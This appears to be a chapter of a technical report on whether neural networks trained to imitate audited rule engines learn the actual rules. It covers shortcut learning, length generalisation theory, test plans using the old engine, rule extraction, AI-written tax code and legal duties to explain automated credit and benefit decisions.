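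When a network disagrees with the rules about a radiology report, it may be correcting them. Only a comparison with doctors' labels, not with the rules' own, can show whether it is. The network trained only on the rules' labels scored 0.977 against those labels on reports set aside from training, and 0.755 against a doctor's labels on the other institution's reports.

Even for ACAS Xu, developers don't have to treat the tables as the right answer. The tables break some of the properties that engineers expected of them, so Boniol and colleagues ask whether the standard should instead be a set of operational requirements. The tables would then be approximations too, and developers would have to test whether both the tables and the networks keep aircraft apart.

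## Why training finds the rule in some cases and not in others

The table compares the main cases. A boundary case here is an input where the rule and the network's likely substitute give different answers, such as an expensive parcel from inside the customs union.

| Task | Share of inputs in training | Boundary cases in training | Surface correlate or partial rule | Steps supervised | What the network recovered |
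|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefit, mixed failures | Tiny | One or two in 2,400 for age | Four of the six conditions | No | About four conditions |
| Welfare benefit, single failures | Tiny | 200 in 2,400 for each condition | The same four, but right only 83% of the time | No | Most of the rule |
| Deduction, answers only | Tiny | Not selected | Number of rules | No | Chains of two or three steps |
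| Deduction, steps written out | Tiny | Not selected | Number of rules | Yes | Nearly everything, on smaller problems |
| Greatest common divisor, base 30 | Tiny | Large divisors rare | Divisors visible in the last digits | No | 27 of the first 100 |
| Long Collatz step, base 24 | Under 0.1% | Long loops rare | Part of the binary ending | No | All but long loops |
| Modular addition, random split | 30% or more | Yes, by chance | None known | No | The whole table |
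| Modular addition, square withheld | 92% to 96% | None | None known | No | All but part of the square |
| Decimal addition from demonstrations | Tiny | Short carries only | None known | Every action | Sums of up to 5,000 digits, in the best runs |
| Sorting lists of 16 | Tiny | Many small gaps almost never | None known | No | Depended on the starting weights |
| Flip-flop | Tiny | Very rare | None known | Every read | All but occasional errors |
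| Sudoku | Tiny | No nearly finished grids | None known | No | 55% of hard puzzles |
| "Jump" commands in SCAN | About 63% | None | "Jump" always stood alone | No | 1% of the withheld commands |
| Planetary orbits | Tiny | None | Fitting an ellipse | No | Orbits but not the force law |
| Collision-avoidance table | 100% | All | None needed | No | 98% of states |

The share of inputs used in training doesn't explain the results by itself. Networks recovered the modular addition table from 30% of its entries, but failed on "jump" with twice that share. The rows of the results table also differ in network design, training time and difficulty, so these differences may explain a pattern across the rows.

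Experiments that change one factor and keep the task fixed are better evidence. Including more boundary cases improved results on the welfare benefit and on nearly finished Sudokus. Supervising intermediate steps made four-digit multiplication learnable, and training on a wider variety of verbs made "jump" learnable. In deduction problems, removing the correlation between the number of rules and the answer helped only partly.

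*Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020) tested how many boundary cases a network needs. The networks read ten numbers and had to detect a pattern, such as the same number twice in a row. In the 200,000 initial training examples, the number 2 appeared exactly when the pattern did, so a network could look for a 2 instead. The researchers then added different quantities of examples with only the 2 or only the pattern, and trained 1,191 recurrent networks in all.

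Adding a small number of pattern-only examples often did harm. With up to about 2,000 of them, or 1% of the data, the networks appeared to switch from one bad rule to another, treating the absence of a 2 as a sign that the pattern was present. Accuracy rose on pattern-only examples but stayed flat or fell on examples with neither feature. Only larger additions improved accuracy on every kind of example.

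The number of examples needed to separate the pattern from the 2 also depended on the pattern. Networks learned to detect a 1 anywhere in the sequence even with very few such examples. When the pattern was repeated neighbours, training on equal numbers of examples with and without it stopped the networks from relying on the 2, but many still did not use the pattern properly.

### The simplest function that fits

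Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, studied what networks learn when some kinds of input never appear in training. They write each yes-or-no input as +1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is then a unique sum of products of inputs, each with its own coefficient. For example, the majority of three votes is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2

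The degree of a function is the number of inputs in its largest product, so this one has degree 3.

Suppose the rule is x₁·x₂, and x₁ is +1 in every training example.

| x₁ | x₂ | Rule: x₁·x₂ | x₂ alone | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | No |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | No |

Suppose the rule is x₁x₂, where each input is +1 or −1, and every training example has x₁ = +1. The function x₂ fits all of these examples and has degree 1 instead of 2, but it is wrong whenever x₁ = −1. More data with x₁ = +1 can't reveal the error.

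Abbe and colleagues call the function x₂ the minimum-degree interpolator. Of all the functions that fit the training data, it puts the least weight on products of the highest degree, then on those of the next highest, and so on. The same principle produces the shortcut in the customs example. If a sample contains no expensive parcels from inside the union, the minimum-degree function that fits it is "charge by value alone".

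The theory has firm support only for simple networks. Abbe and colleagues proved that a network learns approximately the minimum-degree function if it has very many units, training adjusts only its last layer, and the rule depends on a few of many inputs. They also have proofs for some linear networks. The evidence for transformers is experimental. In three tests with 15 inputs, they learned functions very close to the minimum-degree ones. The preference for such functions was weaker in some other networks and at very high learning rates.

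A bias toward low-degree functions can also explain failures on longer problems. Suppose a network learns the parity of three inputs, x₁x₂x₃, from examples with at most one −1. The lowest-degree function that fits them is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2. When two inputs are −1, this gives −3, but the right answer is +1. In general, if no training input has more than r values of −1, some function of degree r or less fits parity on those inputs, and a learner with this bias will learn it.

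### Sensitivity and parity

Transformers have difficulty with parity even when they see every kind of input. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this with average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs of length n.

| Rule | Average sensitivity for 3 bits | For n bits |
|---|---|---|
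| Parity | 3 | n |
| Majority | 1.5 | Grows in proportion to √n |
| First bit | 1 | 1 |

Some settings of a transformer's weights compute parity, but Hahn and Rofin prove that these settings are fragile. For one bit among many to flip the answer, the network has to amplify very small differences, either with large weights or through layer normalization, which rescales the numbers at each position. A slight change to the weights disrupts this amplification.

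A tiny random change to the weights can change a network's output on very long inputs. If the network answers +1 or −1, the average squared change is at least about its average sensitivity divided by the input length. This ratio is 1 for parity but approaches 0 for majority as inputs grow. Gradient descent tends to settle on solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights, so it is unlikely to find one for parity.

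Experiments agree with the theory. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, solutions for parity became more fragile as length increased, while those for majority and the first bit hardly changed. When they trained transformers on part of the truth table for random ten-bit rules, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If a network writes the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each new value depends only on the previous value and one new bit, so the sensitivity of each step stays constant however long the input is. A recurrent network can keep this running parity in its memory, which may be why all 30 of the recurrent networks that He, Wu and colleagues examined learned parity perfectly.

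The theory describes how fragile the solutions are, not how training proceeds, and its guarantees apply only to very long inputs. It also covers only transformers in which every position has access to the whole input, whereas in most language models each position has access only to the input up to that point.

### C-RASP and longer inputs

C-RASP is a small programming language, and transformers can run programs written in it. At each position in the input, a program can store true-or-false values and whole numbers. In the basic version, it can use information from other positions only by counting how many positions so far meet a condition. A transformer can do this counting by spreading its attention evenly.

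For example, this program checks whether brackets balance:

1. At each position, count the opening and closing brackets so far.
2. Mark the position as bad if there are more closing than opening brackets.
3. Count the bad positions.
4. At the end, accept the input if there are no bad positions and the two bracket counts are equal.

Hattie Zhou and colleagues had conjectured that transformers extend a task to longer inputs if a simple program, written in a language similar to C-RASP, solves the task at every length. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, turned part of this conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner picks a transformer that is right on every input up to length n/2 and keeps a measure of complexity close to its minimum. If the task has a C-RASP program, the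 chosen transformers are right up to length n once n is large enough. The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and longer examples eventually rule out each wrong one.

The researchers also trained real transformers on 17 simple languages, using inputs of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the four without.

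Parity has no C-RASP program. Neither does a simplified flip-flop task, because counting can't identify the most recent write. Ordinary addition has no C-RASP program either, which fits the finding that transformers needed letters marking the columns or special position codes to add longer numbers.

### How long the training examples must be

The theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general, even if counts are nested only two deep. Such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any two programs always agree. No algorithm can do that, because a C-RASP program can encode an equation in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such an equation has a solution.

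Real transformers store numbers with limited precision, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that there is a bound on how long the training inputs for such transformers need to be. The required length can grow exponentially with the size of the program, but no faster. This result assumes a perfect learner that sees every input up to that length.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, address an apparent counterexample to the conjecture. If an input can contain at most k ones, a C-RASP program can check parity by listing every even number up to k. Yet transformers fail to generalize to longer inputs on this task even when k is only 50. This may be because the program's length grows in proportion to k, while a program that checks for more than k ones grows only with the number of digits in k. Zetzsche and colleagues prove that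 the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in program size. This bound is exponential in k for the parity task, but only polynomial in k for checking whether an input has more than k ones.

A task may need fewer examples than the upper limit. The explanation also makes the conjecture harder to refute, because one can attribute a failure on any task with a long program to too little data.

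Their proof also implies that if two programs of the limited-precision type ever give different outputs, they do so on some input with a short description, such as "a million zeros, then a one". Highly regular inputs like this exposed faults in the Neural GPU that random tests missed.

Longer examples can also be worth more than additional ones. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, derive a limit on the error of limited-precision transformers trained on N random strings of up to K symbols. The limit is proportional to

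1 / (N × a(K))

Here a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K attempts, each with probability 1/s, where s is the number of different symbols and C is a threshold that depends on the networks. With two symbols and a threshold of 15, a(15) is 1/2¹⁵, or about 0.00003, while a(30) is about 0.57. Doubling the length from 15 to 30 therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of almost 19,000. Increasing the length beyond 30 reduces that number only a little more, because a(K) can't exceed 1.

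### Limits of worked steps

A transformer that writes out steps can in principle carry out any computation. But in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that, with a fixed set of symbols and standard position codes, the guarantee that it generalizes to inputs longer than those in training applies only to problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems, using gates that check whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. Most researchers believe that evaluating nested logical formulas lies outside this class.

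In a long calculation, the network has to find a particular place in its earlier work, and then find the latest value written there, as in the flip-flop task. Kraus and colleagues solve the first problem by giving each place its own label, like the column letters in addition. They solve the second by having the network record changes instead of values, so that it can work out the current value by counting. If a cell starts at 0 and its record reads "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1", there are two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the current value is 1.

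With these two devices, and a supply of labels that grows with the problem, the idealised learner can extend any computation to longer inputs. Transformers trained from scratch on parity, logical formulas and reorderings failed to extend ordinary worked steps to longer inputs, but did better with the new format. As with direct answers, the limit is on what the theory can guarantee, and does not prove that a real network must fail on a particular problem outside TC⁰.

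### A test of seven theories

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026), Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson tested seven theories against experiments on 19 tasks. They trained small transformers on inputs of one size at a time, from 8 to 256. In a separate test, they trained on sizes up to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, trying 27 combinations of network size and position code. A task counted as easy if at least one trained network scored above 90% at the largest size, after adjusting for guessing. The table gives the number of correct predictions.

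| Theory | Main idea | Same size as in training (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Attention only counts | 16 | 13 |
| Star-free | Attention selects one earlier position | 15 | 10 |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth without threshold gates | 12 | 8 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later positions | 12 | 8 |
| TC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with threshold gates | 10 | 8 |
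| MPC | Positions exchange messages in a fixed number of rounds | 10 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | Sensitive rules have fragile solutions | 6 of the 9 it covers | 5 of the 6 it covers |

No theory fits all the results. Three predict that majority is hard because they assume attention can select only a few positions, but transformers learned it and extended it to longer inputs. C-RASP predicts that transformers will struggle to find an earlier copy of the current symbol and report what came after it, because attention in C-RASP can't search for particular content. But small transformers learned this task, and five of the 27 combinations extended it to longer inputs.

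The theories were more reliable when they predicted that a task would be hard. On inputs of the same size as in training, 34 of these 40 predictions were correct (85%), compared with 47 of the 83 predictions that a task would be easy (57%). Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, 11 of which were hard. A theory that predicted that every task would be hard would have been right 11 times, more often than TC⁰ or MPC. Another reason is that a prediction that a task is easy usually means that suitable weights exist, or only that nobody has ruled them out, and neither ensures that training will find them.

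Four theories correctly predict that parity is hard, but three of them may be wrong about why, because they treat it as impossible to represent. Altabaa and colleagues found that their transformers could not fit even the training examples for eight-bit parity, which has only 256 different inputs. They therefore attribute the failure mainly to training, as the sensitivity theory does. Some of Hahn and Rofin's transformers did learn parity on 25 bits, so the difficulty depends on the network and training method.

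Another task was to decide whether two points in a network diagram had a direct link. Transformers failed when trained only on the final answer, but could learn the task when given a label for every link. This is further experimental evidence that intermediate labels help.

The theories describe a single pass through a network, so they explain little about models that reason in steps. When Altabaa and colleagues turned reasoning off, five general-purpose models reliably solved only two kinds of task. With reasoning on, GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved most of the tasks at sizes up to 128.

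### Whether a preference for simple functions helps

A preference for simple rules helps on ordinary held-out tests. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang and colleagues point out that letting a learner consider a million times as many rules adds only about 20 bits to the term for the number of rules in the classical error bound. With 10,000 examples, this raises the bound by about 0.14 percentage points.

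The same preference can prevent a network from recovering the underlying rule when a shorter rule also fits the training data. In nested arithmetic, the result of an inner calculation may be visible and equal the final answer in every training example. Copying it is then simpler than doing the calculation. Yang and colleagues prove that a learner can give perfect answers on complete worked solutions and still fail when it has to solve one of the subproblems alone.

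Boundary cases can make the same preference helpful, but only if there are enough of them. In the x₁·x₂ example, adding the case where x₁ is −1 and x₂ is +1 to training rules out the function x₂, but x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits and still has degree 1. It is wrong on the one remaining case, where it gives −3 instead of +1. x₁·x₂ becomes the simplest function that fits only when that case is also in training. Similarly, a few boundary cases moved the networks that Jha and colleagues trained from one wrong rule to another.

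Whether a rule is simple also depends on the learner. A programmer can write parity in one line, and a recurrent network can compute it by storing one bit. But parity has the highest possible degree and sensitivity, and no C-RASP program can compute it. Sorting also has a short program, but some transformers learned a method that failed on longer lists. So the length of a rule's code in a rule engine is a poor guide to whether a network will learn it.

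## What to check before a learned model replaces an audited rule engine

An organisation that wants to replace a rule engine has to test the particular network it plans to use. It also has to decide which results of the engine's audit it can do without.

### What an audit establishes

An auditor can read each condition in a rule engine, trace it to the law or policy behind it, and change it without touching the others. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) turns legal provisions into Python code and describes the code as a "paper trail" that compliance staff can inspect, test and revise. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the French public finance administration has itself coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language for legislation.

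Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had AI models write US tax forms as code. One function computes the 2025 cap on the deduction for state and local taxes. For an income of A dollars, and for everyone except married people who file separately, the cap is

max(10,000, 40,000 − 0.3 × max(0, A − 500,000))

The cap is $40,000 for incomes up to $500,000, $25,000 at $550,000, and $10,000 at $600,000 and above. An auditor can compare each number in the function with the form's instructions.

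A network trained on the function's outputs has no line that contains the $500,000 threshold. The threshold exists only as the combined effect of many weights, which also affect other answers. An auditor can still test the network's answers, but can't trace a condition to its source or safely change one condition by itself.

### Reasons to replace an engine

Speed and size are common reasons to replace a rule engine with a network, but a network is not always the best way to improve them. For example, exact decision diagrams were faster than the networks at giving collision-avoidance advice without scores. Rules can also need few computing resources. In *Bern2Edge* (2026), rules extracted from a network needed 30 of a chip's arithmetic blocks, while the largest network needed 301 and took about a third longer to answer. The rules were 1.87 percentage points less accurate.

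Networks have a clearer advantage when the input is free text or an image. A rule engine needs facts in defined fields, and hand-written rules for reading text miss unusual wording, as the radiology labeller did.

An organisation may also have lost the source code. If the old program still runs, it can label as many new cases as needed. If only its logs remain, the organisation may be able to reconstruct readable rules from them instead of training a network. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) does this for rules about who may use which resource, and it recovered the original policies perfectly in its tests. But logs, like training data, can leave a rule undetermined if the cases that would reveal a condition never occurred.

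### How much a clean random test proves

Suppose a network disagrees with the engine on a share p of cases. The chance that n random cases contain no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 30,000 cases, the limit is about 1 in 10,000.

| Random cases without a disagreement | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors this allows in 10 million decisions |
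|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The engine supplies the labels, so a larger test requires only more computing time. But the limit on the error rate holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. If a network has not learned a condition that decides the outcome for one applicant in 100,000, it still has a 74% chance of passing a test of 30,000 random cases without an error. It would then make about 100 errors in 10 million decisions, all against or in favour of the same kind of applicant. If a recession made such applicants 50 times as common, the same network would make about 5,000 errors.

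The calculation also assumes that the developers did not use the test cases to improve the network. If they find a disagreement and retrain, they need fresh cases for the next test.

### A test plan that uses the old engine

Random testing is a reasonable start. The following steps look for the errors it is likely to miss:

1. **Enumerate the inputs if possible.** Thirty yes-or-no fields allow about 1.07 billion cases. A network that processes 100,000 cases a second would finish them in three hours, and a perfect score would establish rule recovery. Amounts and dates usually make this impossible. Testing one value from each range that the engine treats alike is not a substitute, because the network may change its answer within a range.
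2. **Test each condition alone.** Take cases that qualify and change them so that exactly one condition fails, as in the targeted test sets for the welfare benefit. A clean test on 3,000 such cases limits the error rate for that condition to 1 in 1,000. With 20 conditions, about 6,000 cases each are enough for 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold together.
3. **Sample both sides of every threshold.** For the tax cap, this means incomes just below and just above $500,000 and $600,000, with the other fields varied. The steps should be as fine as the data, unlike the five-year age steps in the welfare test.
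4. **Draw extra cases from rare groups.** A group that makes up 0.1% of applicants contributes about 30 cases to a random 30,000. A clean result on 30 cases is compatible with an error rate of almost 10% in that group. To estimate the overall error rate after drawing extra cases, multiply each group's error rate by its real share of applicants and add the results.
5. **Compare several training runs.** Different runs may learn different functions, as the sorting networks did, and the engine can settle each disagreement between them. Approval should therefore cover one particular set of weights, not the training procedure.

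Testers can also use the engine's code to measure how thorough a test set is, by counting the branches (alternative paths at decision points) that it exercises. Han and colleagues measured how much of the 2025 tax forms their test returns covered. One set, with at most two examples per form, reached 93% of the cells but only 44% of the branches. A set of 51 returns reached more of the branches, but still only 73%.

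Software can help fill such gaps. CUTECat, a tool for legal code that Han and colleagues mention, runs a program on an example, records the conditions along the way, and searches for inputs that would make the program take a different path. Testing every branch of the engine is still only a minimum for a network, because the network doesn't share those branches and may fail at points where the engine doesn't branch.

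A disagreement can also expose a fault in the engine. When Han and colleagues compared AI-written code with their reference code, they found that the reference code gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit where the tax instructions specify $200,000. If a network had been trained on the reference code's outputs, its labels would have contained that error, and a perfect score against those outputs would not have revealed it.

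### When the rule changes

If a legislature raised the $500,000 threshold to $520,000, a programmer would edit one number. The cap would change only for incomes between $500,000 and $620,000, and tests could confirm that every other result stayed the same.

When a rule changes, developers would have to edit the engine, use it to relabel the training cases, and retrain the network. They would then have to repeat the whole test plan, because retraining can alter any answer. They would therefore still have to maintain the engine after replacing it, unless the rules never change.

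The retrained network may also fail to learn the change. If one return in 200 has an income in the affected range, a network that still applies the old threshold agrees with the new rule on at least 99.5% of returns. Developers can add more cases from that range to the training data, but they then have to check that this did not make other answers worse.

Tax rules change every year. OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program that Han and colleagues used for testing, grew from 24 form programs and 14,114 lines of code for 2024 to 27 form programs and 16,060 lines for 2025.

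### Using a network only to read the inputs

An organisation can keep its engine and use a network to turn letters, forms or reports into the facts the engine needs. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), a language model translates the description of a tax case into a logic program's format, and the program calculates the tax. The researchers acknowledge that their strong results depended on people first translating the statutes by hand, which an organisation with an audited engine has already done for its own rules.

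Reading errors still lead to wrong decisions. If a case has 20 facts and the network reads each correctly 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 20 right in about 90% of cases. But these errors are easier to find than errors in a learned rule. A caseworker or applicant can see that the system recorded £3,500 in savings instead of £2,500, correct the figure and run the engine again.

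A similar division of labour worked in the deduction experiments, where a network proposed each rule and an ordinary program applied it.

### Extracting rules from the network

Researchers have extracted readable rules from trained networks since the late 1980s. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) points out that most methods train an ordinary network and then extract rules that only approximate it. To avoid this mismatch, the paper proposes units that, under certain conditions, correspond exactly to logical formulas.

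The gap between a network and the rules meant to describe it can be large. In *Bern2Edge*, a set of about 44 rules agreed with its network on 91.8% of cases in Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from census records. At that rate, the rules would disagree with the network on about 820,000 of 10 million decisions.

*NeuroRule* shows how short extracted rules can be. When its evolutionary search optimized only for agreement with the network, the average rule set had 39 to 197 conditions, depending on the clinical dataset and split. Rewarding brevity as well reduced the average to between 1.5 and 14, with little loss of accuracy. When random inputs had to replace the original data, accuracy on familiar cases fell by 0.7 to 7.5 points.

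Short rules are easier to review, but favoring them can hinder rule recovery. A search that rewards short rules and average agreement is likely to drop a condition that rarely decides the answer. For the 1993 welfare benefit, it could drop age and distance even if the network had learned them. If the network had not learned them, their absence from the extracted rules would be a useful warning, but a reviewer couldn't tell which had happened without testing the network.

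It is also difficult to prove that an extracted rule always holds for a network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that for some kinds of rule the problem is co-NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Extraction makes most sense when the original engine is gone. An organisation that still has the engine would be converting its rules into a network and back, and could lose conditions in each conversion.

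### Having an AI model write the rules as code

General-purpose AI models can now write large rule engines from legal instructions. This differs from the uses covered so far because the finished program computes the answers and people can audit it. It could save a lot of time and money. Han and colleagues cite figures of $16 million and more than two years for Direct File, the US tax authority's own filing system.

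In Han and colleagues' method, a model writes one function for each cell of a tax form. A program runs the functions on example returns with known values for every cell. The model rewrites any function that gives a wrong value, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds. Han and colleagues then tested the finished code on separate returns written by accountants. The table gives the share of 2025 returns for which the code got every cell right.

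| Method | GPT-6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 38% | 40% |
| Model answers directly, with web search | 66% | 64% |
| Model writes code once | 95% | 52.5% |
| Model revises all its code after errors | 100% | 95% |
| Model repairs individual cells | 100% | 85% |

The two groups of results appear to cover different numbers of returns. The scores for direct answers are all multiples of 2%, which fits 50 returns, while those for code are multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40. Different sample sizes can't explain a difference as large as GPT-6's. But a perfect score on 40 returns is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%, so the code would still need the kind of testing described above.

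Code allows a stronger check than testing. Han and colleagues had an AI agent use Lean, a proof checker, to compare 50 cells written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference code. The agent proved 43 cells equivalent for every input and found a counterexample for each of the other seven. Six were errors in the AI-written code, and the seventh was the mistake about widowed taxpayers. In one of the six, the code looked for a field called "SpouseDOB" when the label was "SpouseDOB:", so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older. Adding the colon fixes this error, but a random test with few older couples could miss it.

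*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a commercial system that also has AI models write the rules, which are then applied by a solver, a program that checks logical and numerical constraints. The authors work for the company that sells it. The system matched the expected answer in all 225 test scenarios, but they attribute this to the solver faithfully executing the written rules, so the score doesn't show that the rules match the law. Their evidence about models that answer directly is more useful. GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026 under the same model name. Nobody had announced the change, and an audit from March would no longer have described the system in use.

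A program gives the same output for the same input until someone edits it. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) adds that AI use doesn't grow with the number of decisions, because the model only writes the code.

The main risk is a plausible but incorrect rule. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that models can produce such rules, especially from ambiguous text, and calls for rigorous validation. For this validation, an organisation whose old engine still runs can use it to label test cases for the new code as easily as for a network. If the engine's source code survives, a proof may replace some of the tests.

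### Legal duties to give reasons

In the US, Regulation B requires lenders that refuse credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason and name any factor that triggered automatic refusal, but doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

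This creates a problem for a lender that lets a network decide and takes the reasons from the old engine. Both may refuse the same applicant but rely on different factors. The first welfare networks ignored distance, for example, so a notice that gave distance as the reason would have named a factor that played no part in the decision. Under the commentary, a lender may choose reasons in several ways, including by comparing an applicant's score on each factor with the average. That suits a scorecard that gives separate points for each factor, but most networks don't divide their output like this.

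In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The withdrawal notice did not question the content of the guidance, as NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out, and the duty itself comes from the regulation. The amendments to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 concern other matters, such as disparate impact, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*.

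Requirements for explaining decisions vary across US public benefits programmes. For Medicaid, which provides health cover to people on low incomes, federal regulation 42 CFR 431.210 requires notices of adverse decisions to give the specific reasons and the specific regulations that support them. A network that outputs only "not eligible" doesn't provide the reasons and citations that a rule engine can provide when its conditions are linked to their legal sources.

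EU data protection law covers automated decisions about credit and benefits. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a judgment about a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The company responsible for an automated decision must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The court suggests it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company can work this out for a network by varying the inputs, but describing the principles the network applies is much harder.

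Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation when a decision with significant adverse effects relies on a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules defined by people, so replacing a rule engine with a network could bring a system under the Act for the first time.

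It is less clear when people can start relying on Article 86. Under the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the sections that classify and regulate high-risk systems apply later. For stand-alone systems, Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the later date as 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the delayed sections but depends on their classification of high-risk systems, so people may not be able to rely on it before then.
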